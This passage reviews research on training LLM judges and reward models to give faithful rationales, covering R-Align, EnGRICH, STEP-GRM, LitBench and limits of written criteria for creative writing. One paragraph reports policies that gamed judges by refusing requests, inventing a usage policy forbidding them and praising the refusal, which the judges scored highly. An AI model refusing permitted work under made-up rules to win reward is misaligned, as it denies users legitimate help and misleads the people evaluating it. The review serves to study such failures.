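Lai and colleagues tested whether poor reasons matter when a developer only needs the verdicts. They used RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B as reward models for the same policy, Qwen3-8B. The two judges' accuracy differed by less than a point on the three test sets, and both gave the policy steadily higher rewards during training. But the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

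In this setup, the policy never receives the judge's reasons. It receives a reward of +1 when the judge prefers its response to a fixed reference response and −1 otherwise, so the reasons can affect the policy only through the verdicts on new responses. A judge that favors bullet points may do well on a fixed test set but fail once the policy has learned to put everything in bullet points.

Lai and colleagues trained policies with seven judges in all and compared each policy's average score on eight tests with its judge's accuracy and fidelity score. The first two rows below give the correlations they reported. The last two give the correlations recalculated without RRM-32B, using the published scores of the other six judges.

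| Correlation with policy quality | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy, seven judges | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Fidelity score, seven judges | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Accuracy, without RRM-32B | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Fidelity score, without RRM-32B | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

Accuracy looks like a weak predictor of policy quality mostly because of one judge, RRM-32B. Without that judge, the fidelity score is still the better predictor on all three sets, but six judges are too few to establish how much better. The fidelity score also includes accuracy, since it counts only correct verdicts, so these figures don't show how well spurious correctness alone predicts policy quality. No such correlation is available for rationale consistency, because Wang and colleagues compared only two trained judges as reward models.

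### A reward for matching the reference

R-Align trains a judge with a reward of 1 if the verdict is correct and the rationale passes the meta-judge's check, and 0 otherwise. A judge that prefers pasta response A for its brevity therefore earns 0, the same as if it had preferred B. GPT-OSS-120B serves as the meta-judge during training because calling Gemini for every judgment would cost too much. Lai and colleagues compared R-Align with outcome-only training using the same pairs and settings.

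| | HelpSteer3 accuracy (%) | RewardBench 2 accuracy (%) | PPE votes accuracy (%) | HelpSteer3 spurious correctness (%) | PPE votes spurious correctness (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 72.9 | 82.7 | 62.2 | 45.8 | 45.2 |
| Outcome-only | 72.9 | 89.2 | 63.7 | 44.6 | 47.4 |
| R-Align | 73.1 | 89.8 | 63.6 | 34.6 | 34.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 74.1 | 87.9 | 65.2 | 40.0 | 36.9 |
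| Outcome-only | 75.5 | 88.1 | 65.7 | 46.9 | 45.7 |
| R-Align | 76.3 | 92.0 | 65.7 | 29.2 | 26.9 |

(The RewardBench 2 scores are higher than those in earlier sections because Lai and colleagues split each set of four responses into three pairs.)

Outcome-only training made the 14B judge more accurate but made its reasons worse. R-Align improved the reasons at both model sizes, as expected from its reward, but had only a small effect on accuracy. Compared with outcome-only training, the 14B judge gained 3.9 points on RewardBench 2, but neither judge predicted PPE's votes any better.

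Wang and colleagues multiply the reward for a correct verdict by a score for the judge's list of reasons. The score is average precision, a measure from information retrieval that gives more credit for matches near the top of the list. In the pasta example, the judge's second and fourth reasons matched human reasons. Precision is 0.5 at both positions, because one of the first two reasons matched and two of the first four did. Adding the two precisions and dividing by the number of human reasons, three, gives a score of 0.33. If the judge had listed the two matching reasons first, the score would have been 0.67.

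Unlike outcome-only rewards, these scores also provide a training signal when every sampled judgment is correct.

The gains in accuracy were larger here. The baseline used the same training pipeline with outcome-only rewards:

| Accuracy (%) | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B, outcome-only | 83.6 | 70.0 |
| with rewards for reasons | 86.7 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, outcome-only | 84.9 | 75.7 |
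| with rewards for reasons | 87.1 | 82.0 |

Both benchmarks mostly test whether a judge can recognize a correct answer. Annotators' reasons often point to a specific error, so they contain information about correctness that a label lacks. That may explain why Wang and colleagues found gains of six to nine points on JudgeBench, while R-Align did not improve vote prediction.

Rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 fell from 0.25 to 0.21 during outcome-only training, but rose to 0.37 when training also rewarded the reasons. According to DeepSeek-R1's labels, the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62% under outcome-only training. Such praise almost disappeared when reasons were rewarded too. Rewarding only the reasons didn't work, because the judge then gave verdicts that contradicted them.

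### Gains in the trained policies

Both papers report better policies. The next table groups Lai and colleagues' eight tests. The first group has two mathematics contests, a science test and a coding test, and the chat group has WildBench, Arena-Hard v2 and MultiChallenge.

| Judge used to train the policy | Mathematics, science, code | IFBench | Chat | All eight tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
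| None (starting policy) | 64.2 | 32.0 | 47.4 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 62.8 | 35.0 | 59.6 | 58.1 |
| 8B, outcome-only | 59.5 | 30.3 | 64.1 | 57.6 |
| 8B, R-Align | 62.5 | 26.9 | 66.8 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 62.6 | 29.6 | 64.4 | 59.1 |
| 14B, outcome-only | 61.9 | 31.6 | 65.2 | 59.4 |
| 14B, R-Align | 63.4 | 31.6 | 69.5 | 61.7 |

Policies trained with R-Align judges scored a little over two points higher overall than those trained with outcome-only judges. The gains are clearest in chat, where language models score the responses. On mathematics, science and code, training with any of the judges left the policy worse than it started, and R-Align mainly made the decline smaller. On IFBench, where programs check whether a response follows precise instructions, R-Align's 8B judge produced the worst policy of all.

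Wang and colleagues evaluated their policies only on Arena-Hard v2. The score on hard prompts rose from 19.1% with the outcome-only judge to 21.2% with the judge trained on reasons, but the confidence intervals overlap. On creative writing, the score rose from 62.0% to 69.1%.

### Human critiques and how EnGRICH extends them

HelpSteer3 is the main source of human reference reasons. Its annotators compare two responses to a question, label the one they prefer and write a justification for their choice. The questions cover general topics, science, code and tasks in other languages, and several annotators assess each pair. Asking for reasons also encourages annotators to read more carefully.

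Most preference datasets, however, contain only labels. EnGRICH uses 12,000 HelpSteer3 pairs with human critiques to supervise a judge's reasons on another 48,000 pairs that lack critiques.

First, a large model, Qwen3.7-Max, turns each human critique into a rubric of key points that a sound judgment of the pair should make. For the pasta pair, the rubric might be:

1. B is wrong about how altitude affects boiling.
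2. A's advice to cook for longer is correct.
3. B contains unnecessary praise.

These criteria apply to the judge's rationale, whereas OpenRubrics and most of the other methods write criteria for the responses. A rubric generator learns to write such key points from the prompt and the two responses. A verifier then learns to label each point according to whether the judge made it correctly, left it out or got it wrong. With m correct, u missing and e wrong points, the rationale's score is

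F1 = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

If the judge explained B's physics error, left out the correctness of A's advice and attributed B's unnecessary praise to A, each count would be 1 and the score would be 2/5. An error lowers the score more than an omission does. The judge's reward is 0 for a wrong verdict and 1 plus a multiple of this score for a correct one. Unlike in R-Align, a correct verdict with poor reasons still gets a higher reward than a wrong verdict.

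When all the sampled judgments of a pair are wrong, the judge gets the rubric and the verifier's labels for one of those judgments and tries again. It isn't told the preference label or that its verdict was wrong. If the new verdict is right, the revised judgment replaces the old one in training.

The rubric generator keeps learning during this process. A rubric gets a higher reward if it scores judgments with correct verdicts above judgments with wrong ones. On pairs with human critiques, its scores must also rank the judgments in the same order as the human-derived rubric does. After training, the judge runs on its own.

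Li and colleagues compared EnGRICH with other ways of using the critiques. The table gives average accuracy over seven test sets.

| Training method | Training pairs | Qwen3-4B (%) | Gemma3-12B (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | – | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Imitating human critiques | 12,000 | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| Rewards for rationale consistency | 12,000 | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| Outcome-only | 60,000 | 65.9 | 67.4 |
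| RM-NLHF | 60,000 | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 60,000 | 69.2 | 70.3 |

Imitating the critiques directly worked poorly and made the smaller judge worse. Rewarding rationale consistency on the 12,000 critiqued pairs nearly matched outcome-only training on five times as many pairs. This suggests that critiques make each pair more informative, but confirming it would require an outcome-only judge trained on the same 12,000 pairs.

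RM-NLHF is the fairest comparison for EnGRICH because it uses all 60,000 pairs. It rewards similarity to the human critique and trains another model to estimate that reward for pairs without one. It scored within a third of a point of outcome-only training, while EnGRICH scored about three points above outcome-only training with both base models. On HelpSteer3's own human labels, EnGRICH's gain was 1.9 points.

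The ablation with Gemma3-12B shows where the improvement comes from. (The averages follow from the published scores.)

| Version | Average accuracy (%) | Correct verdicts with unreliable reasons (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full EnGRICH | 70.3 | 17.1 |
| No second attempts | 69.3 | 19.9 |
| No reward for reasons | 68.2 | 25.8 |
| Rubrics used only on pairs with human critiques | 67.4 | 22.1 |
| Rubric generator fixed after learning from critiques | 66.7 | 23.0 |

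When Li and colleagues limited the rubrics to the pairs with human critiques, the judge was no more accurate than with outcome-only training. When they froze the rubric generator after it had learned from people, the judge did slightly worse than that. So the accuracy gain depended on the generator's further training, in which four fifths of the pairs had only labels. On those pairs, training rewards a key point because it separates right verdicts from wrong ones, whether or not an annotator would have mentioned it.

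The human critiques still helped. Li and colleagues kept the same 60,000 pairs and labels and varied how many pairs had critiques, from zero to 12,000. Accuracy and the quality of the judge's reasons both rose with the number of critiques.

EnGRICH also gives the best evidence of a policy gain measured without a language model. On IFEval, where programs check the responses, a policy trained with an outcome-only judge fell from 84.8% to 83.7%, while one trained with EnGRICH rose to 87.1%. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-adjusted win rate was 42.8% with EnGRICH and 40.5% with the outcome-only judge.

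### STEP-GRM: separate checks on the rubric and its application

A judge that writes its own rubric can go wrong by choosing poor criteria or by misapplying good ones. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) supervise the two steps separately. Their judge, STEP-GRM, writes a rubric, compares A and B on each criterion, allowing ties, and then gives a verdict.

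For the rubric, training uses a reference written by a much larger Qwen model. The judge writes its judgment without seeing the reference, then calculates how likely each word would have been with the reference in its prompt. Training favors the words that the reference makes more likely.

A separate model decides which response is better on each criterion. It sees the prompt, the two responses and that one criterion, but not the judge's verdict or other criteria. The judge earns a reward for each criterion-level decision that matches this model's. Suppose the judge prefers pasta response A and rates A better on accuracy, brevity and friendliness. The separate model would probably rate B friendlier, so the judge would earn no reward for changing its friendliness decision to fit its verdict.

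| | RewardBench and RM-Bench accuracy, 4B judge (%) | HelpSteer3 accuracy (%) | Match with human criteria (%) | Correct decisions on matched criteria (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised training only | 77.6 | 72.8 | 30.2 | 58.6 |
| Outcome-only reinforcement learning | 78.3 | 74.9 | 27.4 | 54.3 |
| STEP-GRM | 79.7 | 76.7 | 35.3 | 65.8 |
| without rubric supervision | 78.9 | 76.2 | 28.8 | 63.4 |
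| without criterion-level supervision | 78.6 | 75.6 | 32.5 | 56.5 |

Training on outcomes alone again raised accuracy but made the reasons worse. Each kind of supervision mainly improved the step it targeted. Removing rubric supervision lowered the match with human criteria by 6.5 points, and removing criterion-level supervision lowered the share of correct decisions by 9.3 points. The effects on accuracy were much smaller, with the two kinds of supervision together adding 1.4 points on the two benchmarks and 1.8 on HelpSteer3.

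The checking model's training mattered more than its size. A 4B model trained for this narrow task produced a better judge (79.7%) than a 32B model without that training (78.9%).

Two related methods check the judge's reasoning in other ways. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses no reference explanations. It treats a rationale as a "decision certificate" and scores it on whether its claims are true, cover the important issues and support the verdict. DPO then trains the judge partly on pairs of judgments whose verdicts are both correct but whose rationales score differently. With Qwen3-8B, this raised accuracy over verdict-only training from 73.5% to 76.2% on RM-Bench and from 48.3% to 52.0% on JudgeBench. A language model still decides which issues are important. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has the judge list the differences between two responses,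 mark which ones matter and build its rubric from those. The reward counts only as many of the judge's claims as the reference contains, so a longer list brings no advantage. The 8B version averages 81.1% on RewardBench and RM-Bench, close to the 81.5% of the 8B STEP-GRM.

### When a stronger judge sets the standard

It is hard to tell whether a policy has really improved when the only measure is another judge's approval. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, March 2026) simplified the problem by using one strong model's scores, from 0 to 9, as the standard of quality. Smaller Qwen3 judges learned to predict the scores that this model, GPT-OSS-120B, gave to responses. Some judges output only a number, while others learned to reproduce GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning and then continued with reinforcement learning. Each judge then served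 as the reward model for a policy, and GPT-OSS-120B evaluated the resulting policies on new prompts.

After training, judges with and without reasoning agreed with GPT-OSS-120B to a similar degree on a fixed test set, but the policies trained with them differed. Policies trained with judges that only output scores learned to get high scores from those judges, while GPT-OSS-120B rated them lower and lower. Policies trained with reasoning judges got high ratings from GPT-OSS-120B. Giving the score-only judges rubrics written by GPT-OSS-120B did not close the gap. The reasoning judges needed access to GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning, which fits the other evidence that supervising the reasons affects how a judge performs as a reward model.

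The policies had earned these high ratings by learning to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that prohibited it and then declare the refusal appropriate. Both GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1, the usual judge for Arena-Hard v2, gave such responses high scores. The evidence for several of the policy gains from R-Align and rationale consistency also comes from Arena-Hard v2. Those policies may not have used the same trick, but a higher score on that test is weak evidence of a better policy unless someone also reads the responses.

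### Whose reasons are they?

R-Align and similar methods assume that the reference contains the reasons behind the label. For most of R-Align's training pairs, and for its tests on RewardBench 2 and PPE, Gemini 3 Pro saw the label when it wrote the reference, so the leakage objection to RationalRewards applies here too. Gemini's instructions rank factual accuracy and adherence to the request above tone, brevity and formatting. As with CDRRM's rubrics, the reference could therefore cite the boiling point when the voter was actually irritated by B's praise. A judge that correctly identified the irritation would then count as spuriously correct, and training would teach it to cite the boiling point instead.

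Gemini's results support this concern. On PPE it predicted 62.7% of the votes, fewer than Qwen3-14B did, yet its spurious correctness was 1.6%. Gemini had also written the references and served as the meta-judge, so the low rate largely reflects its agreement with its own output. On HelpSteer3, where the references draw on annotators' comments, its spurious correctness was 5.6%.

Lai and colleagues acknowledge that a preference can have several valid explanations, but argue that other strong models, such as GPT-5, also have low rates, which suggests that the reasons are fairly objective. This is convincing for RewardBench 2, where most pairs contain a known error, but for votes it may only show that strong models explain preferences in similar ways.

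Human justifications are closer to the annotator's reasons, but language models edit them before use. For R-Align, Gemini merges the comments on each pair and, when annotators disagree, favors comments that point out an objective error over those that express a taste. For rationale consistency, GPT-5 removes general subjective statements. The annotator's own account may also be incomplete, since someone who immediately disliked B's tone could write about the boiling point because it makes a better argument. A rationale consistency of 0.4 is hard to interpret without knowing how many of one annotator's reasons a second annotator would give.

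Reasons may be useful even if they aren't the annotator's own. Decision certificates improved accuracy without any reference explanation, and EnGRICH's gains depended on key points learned largely from labels. A direct test would train the same judge on the same pairs, once with the annotators' reasons, once with a model's reasons for the same labels, and once with reasons taken from other pairs. Just and colleagues tried a version of the last condition by shuffling the rationales for RDPO, and it ruined the policy. This shows that reasons have to fit the pair, but a model's plausible reasons would also fit it.

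## Creative writing: preferences that are hard to put into criteria

The methods described so far assume that someone can state the reasons for a preference. This is easy for the pasta question, where one response gets the physics wrong. But readers may agree on which of two competent stories is better and still struggle to explain why. Researchers have used creative writing to test whether written reasoning helps a judge when there are few errors to find, and how well a list of criteria can predict people's preferences.

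### Pairs matched for correctness

WritingPreferenceBench, first released in October 2025, contains 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of responses to writing tasks. To build it, Ying, Li and colleagues (*Beyond Correctness*, 2026) had 20 language models write five responses to each task. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the responses for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the task. Trained annotators graded the rest from 0 to 3, where 2 means competent but predictable and 3 means original enough to publish. The researchers kept a pair if at least two of three annotators ranked the responses in the same order, the grades differed by at least one point, and the lengths weren't too far apart.

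The pairs are less closely matched than this suggests. The lengths of preferred English responses vary three times as much as those of rejected ones, so the two responses in a pair can't always be close in length. The median grade of rejected Chinese responses is 1, which also covers awkward wording and answers in the wrong language. The tasks include meeting minutes and product manuals as well as poems and stories.

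### One judge behind the 81.8%

Ying and colleagues report in their abstract that scalar reward models are 52.7% accurate and that generative ones, which reason before giving a verdict, are 81.8% accurate. The first figure is an average of four models over both languages, but the second is the English score of a single model, the 7B version of RM-R1 built on Qwen2.5.

| Preference accuracy (%) | English | Chinese |
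| --- | --- | --- |
| AceMath 7B, scalar | 46.8 | 53.5 |
| Skywork 8B, scalar | 53.1 | 52.0 |
| Skywork 27B, scalar | 46.8 | 51.2 |
| RM-Mistral 7B, scalar | 62.6 | 55.6 |
| RM-R1 7B, from a DeepSeek model | 56.8 | 50.3 |
| RM-R1 14B, from a DeepSeek model | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| RM-R1 7B, from Qwen2.5 | 81.8 | 73.3 |

The other two RM-R1 judges average 58%, and neither beats the best scalar model in English. The scalar average is also doubtful because the English scores for AceMath, a mathematics reward model, match those of the 27B Skywork model in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error.

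None of these comparisons holds the base model and training data fixed. All three RM-R1 judges reason, so reasoning can't explain why one 7B version beat the other by 25 points in English. Writing criteria might have helped, since the Qwen versions do so in the original RM-R1 design and the DeepSeek versions don't. However, the 14B DeepSeek version beat the 7B Qwen version when OpenRubrics tested them on HelpSteer3's human labels. The 81.8% result needs independent replication before anyone relies on it.

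Ying and colleagues also prompted 14 general-purpose models from 2025 to act as judges. Their accuracy averaged 53.9%, and models with built-in reasoning did no better than the others. Doubao-1.5-Pro, which has no special reasoning mode, had the best English score, 68.7%. OpenAI's o3 at its high reasoning setting scored 48.1% in English and 42.0% in Chinese. On 600 pairs, 42% is too far below 50% to be chance. Unless many of its answers were unreadable and counted as errors, o3's choices differed systematically from the annotators'.

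Accuracy varied widely between genres. On Chinese poetry, AceMath scored 18.2% and the 27B Skywork model scored 81.8%. The genre probably has only 11 pairs, since these percentages match two and nine correct rankings out of 11. Random guessing on 11 pairs would give accuracy a standard deviation of 15 points, so much of the spread in the smallest genres could be noise.

Thirteen of the 14 prompted judges scored below 50% on English scripts, and three scored 17.4%, although all 14 scored at least 50% on English poetry. In scripts, the judges seem to share a preference that the annotators didn't have.

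### LitBench: stories ranked by Reddit votes

A better controlled experiment in *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) found that written reasoning made judges less accurate. The paper uses pairs of stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post a premise and others write stories about it. Both stories in a pair share a premise, and the label marks the one with more upvotes.

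Votes reflect more than quality, so Fein and colleagues removed some other influences. They dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes and pairs with nearly equal votes. The winner also had to be the later of the two stories, so that it couldn't have won by being visible for longer. They also removed pairs until the longer story won as often as the shorter one. This left 43,827 training pairs and 2,480 test pairs. Li and colleagues later used the test set, with its repeated comparisons, as one of the tests for EnGRICH.

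The filtering made a large difference. A small scalar model trained on more than a million pairs without the length correction reached only 70% on the test set and strongly preferred longer stories.

| Judge | Agreement with votes (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted | 73 |
| Scalar model, trained | 78 |
| Judge trained to give only a verdict | 78 |
| Judge trained to reason, then give a verdict | 72 |

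The LitBench result contradicts Ying and colleagues' conclusion that judging creative writing requires explicit reasoning. LitBench is stronger evidence because its trained judges learned from the same preference pairs and differed mainly in whether they wrote a rationale first.

This result doesn't show that every kind of reasoning hurts. The reasoning judge learned from rationales by GPT-4.1, which agreed with only 70.2% of the votes when prompted as a judge. If GPT-4.1 wrote the rationales without seeing the votes, many would have argued for the story that lost. If it saw the votes, the leakage objection to RationalRewards applies. Fein and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, so they didn't test whether reinforcement learning would teach the judge to reason better. The reasoning judges also improved with size, up to 74%, while judges that gave only a verdict did equally well at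 every size.

Fein and colleagues checked which features of the prompted judges' explanations went with correct verdicts. Judges were right more often when they discussed the plot, but most other features, all drawn from creative writing textbooks, had little relation to accuracy. The researchers also read 50 pairs themselves. Winning stories often had a twist or a good joke, while losing ones felt dry or confusing. Grammatical errors rarely decided the outcome.

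### What can be checked, stated and learned

In October 2026, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure how much of a preference criteria can capture. They divide the preference for a text X into four parts:

Preference(X) = V(X) + A(X) + T(X) + ε(X)

V is what a program can check, A is what a language model can judge from a written criterion, and T is what a model trained on people's choices predicts beyond V and A. The last part, ε, is noise and individual taste.

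Suppose two invented stories about a lighthouse keeper end like this, and readers prefer A:

> A: I lit the lamp, and saw how many of them had been waiting for the dark to end.
>
> B: I lit the lamp, and every ship came home, and I finally understood what courage means.

A program can count words and paragraphs, and a judge can apply a criterion such as "The ending is unexpected", which A meets better than B. If a model trained on thousands of votes predicts A's success better than the programs and criteria together, perhaps because of A's rhythm or what A leaves unsaid, the difference is part of T.

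Spangher and colleagues compare three predictors. The first combines the results of programs. The second adds criteria. Gemma 4, an open model with 31 billion parameters, applies them one at a time and outputs a single token for satisfied, partly satisfied, not satisfied or not applicable. The third, the full model, is Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on the texts and labels, with or without the criterion scores, whichever works better.

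The criteria come from several automatic methods. In one, a language model reads texts with their labels and proposes criteria to explain the labels. It then sees examples that the criteria get wrong and proposes more. For stories, the useful criteria included deliberate contrasts of image and tone, sentences that flow when read aloud, and small tensions that keep people reading.

The dataset has 2.8 million texts and 42 prediction tasks in code, mathematics, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humor. The tasks are to predict choices people made in their normal activities, such as accepting papers, awarding prizes or voting. The table gives ROC-AUC (AUC), the measure used in the dementia experiments. The last column compares how far each predictor's AUC exceeds 0.5, the value expected from guessing.

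| AUC | Programs | Programs and criteria | Full model | Share beyond criteria (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Upvotes for stories, r/WritingPrompts | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 43 |
| Followers of serial novels, Royal Road | 0.610 | 0.632 | 0.699 | 34 |
| Editors' picks in flash fiction, Wigleaf | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.593 | None |
| Upvotes for jokes | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 15 |
| Votes for Stack Overflow answers | 0.638 | 0.710 | 0.728 | 8 |
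| Citations of papers | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 42 |

For story upvotes, programs account for 37% of what the full model can predict, criteria add 19%, and neither captures the remaining 43%. Jokes were much easier to describe in criteria than stories. Across all fields, the gaps were largest for votes by large groups and smallest for selections by experts. The flash fiction result is less informative than it looks, because the full model was trained on only about 1,250 stories.

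"Checkable" also means less for stories than it does for code. One program meant to measure classical plot structure gives higher scores to stories with more words, more paragraphs, and a high density of words ending in "-ed" or "-ing" after the opening third. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that, outside code, their programs mostly measure surface features of the text. Only 17 of the 940 program-based features test whether something works, and all 17 are for predicting which code changes a project accepts.

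### Controls for missing criteria, poor wording and weak judges

The gap for stories could simply mean that the search missed important criteria. Going from 8 to 144 criteria raised AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the fitted curve levels off at 0.668. (Mix-GRM's researchers similarly found that judging on more principles hardly improved predictions of human votes.)

Spangher and colleagues also borrow a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't yet seen. If a large share μ of the latest proposals are new, many criteria are probably still undiscovered. Let G be the improvement in AUC from the criteria that the search has added. The bound is

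Gain from undiscovered criteria ≤ G × μ / (1 − μ)

For stories, the search raised AUC from 0.650 to 0.665, so G is 0.015. If half of the latest proposals were new and the search finds the most valuable criteria first, the remaining criteria could add at most another 0.015, far less than the gap of 0.127. A single overlooked criterion could close the gap only if it added at least 22 times as much as the best round of the search.

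The criteria might also be badly worded, or the judge too weak to apply them. Rewriting the judge's prompts until they stopped improving added at most 0.05 to the score on any task, and extrapolating to an ideal judge added at most 0.031. On story upvotes, five judges using the same 45 criteria scored between 0.619 and 0.660. The strongest judge scored highest, and the weakest added almost nothing to the programs' score.

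Adding both maximum gains to the story result gives 0.746, below the full model's 0.792. But the researchers left out judges that reason before answering, because these don't fit the single-token format. Such judges might recognize qualities like subtext better.

Combining the criterion scores in other ways didn't raise accuracy, and using separate criteria models for different groups of stories didn't narrow the gap. Spangher and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the full model's scores from the criteria. The part they couldn't reconstruct accounted for 85% of the gap, so the full model uses information that the criterion scores don't contain.

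### Incomplete criteria or cues that readers would reject

That information could be a real quality of the stories that nobody has yet described well enough, or a cue that predicts votes but that readers wouldn't accept as a reason to prefer a story. For example, the full model might detect the style of a popular author whose followers upvote everything. Spangher and colleagues can't rule this out because they have no record of who wrote the stories. More of the successful stories also contain notes added after posting (1,439 against 866), because authors return to edit posts that do well.

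They identified 70 such cues for stories, partly by asking a language model whether each feature reflects quality. Removing the cues from the full model's predictions lowered its AUC from 0.792 to 0.737, which would reduce the gap to the criteria from 0.127 to 0.072. In a separate test, they gave the cues to the criteria model as well, and the full model still added 0.099.

However, some of the removed cues may be legitimate. The removed cues most strongly related to votes were short and broken-up paragraphs, blank lines, and the amount of dialogue punctuation. Readers may enjoy a story partly for its broken rhythm, in which case removing these cues would also remove some of the quality.

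The evidence for this gap is much weaker on other tasks. After the same correction on 13 tasks, the full model still outperformed the criteria on only three: story upvotes, paper citations, and whether a US agency agreed with a public comment. Spangher and colleagues consider the correction too strict, for the reason just given, and don't count the other ten results against their claim, but those results don't support it either.

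People also seem able to name some of what the criteria miss. When two annotators read texts that the full model rated much higher than the criteria did, they often mentioned clear writing, a twist or novelty. Novelty is easy to state as a criterion but hard to judge from a single story. The full model trained on thousands of stories from the same forum, so it may have learned which ideas are common there. But new criteria based on observations like these closed at most 0.025 of the gap.

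The most direct test of the first explanation would be to have experienced editors write criteria for each premise, since no expert wrote any for these experiments. In RubricBench, experts included implicit requirements that models had missed, and their rubrics worked far better. If a judge using the editors' criteria performed nearly as well as the full model, the automatic criteria were incomplete. If it didn't, human readers could apply the same criteria to check whether the language model had applied them poorly.

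Testing for unwanted cues requires changing the stories. An editor could break the lighthouse ending into three short lines without changing a word. If the full model's score rose but new readers liked the story no better, the model would be relying on a cue that correlates with votes without influencing them. If the readers' preference changed too, the line breaks would be influencing them, and one could ask whether they accept that as a reason.

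Spangher and colleagues found that when the full model and the criteria picked different stories for the same premise, the full model's pick was the favorite 1.5 times as often as the criteria's pick. But the favorite was the story with the most upvotes, so a model that recognized popular authors would also do well on this test. Ruling this out would require readers to choose between the stories without seeing authors' names or votes.

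Fein and colleagues also tested the scalar model trained on Reddit votes with new readers. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote stories for 40 premises, and the model selected the best and worst for each. Readers chose the highest-ranked story 57% of the time and the lowest-ranked 41% of the time. The model had therefore learned something that other readers also value, but the margin is small for stories at opposite ends of its ranking, especially for a model that agreed with 78% of Reddit users' choices. The new readers may have had different tastes from Reddit users, the generated stories may have been too similar, or the model may have relied on cues specific to the forum.
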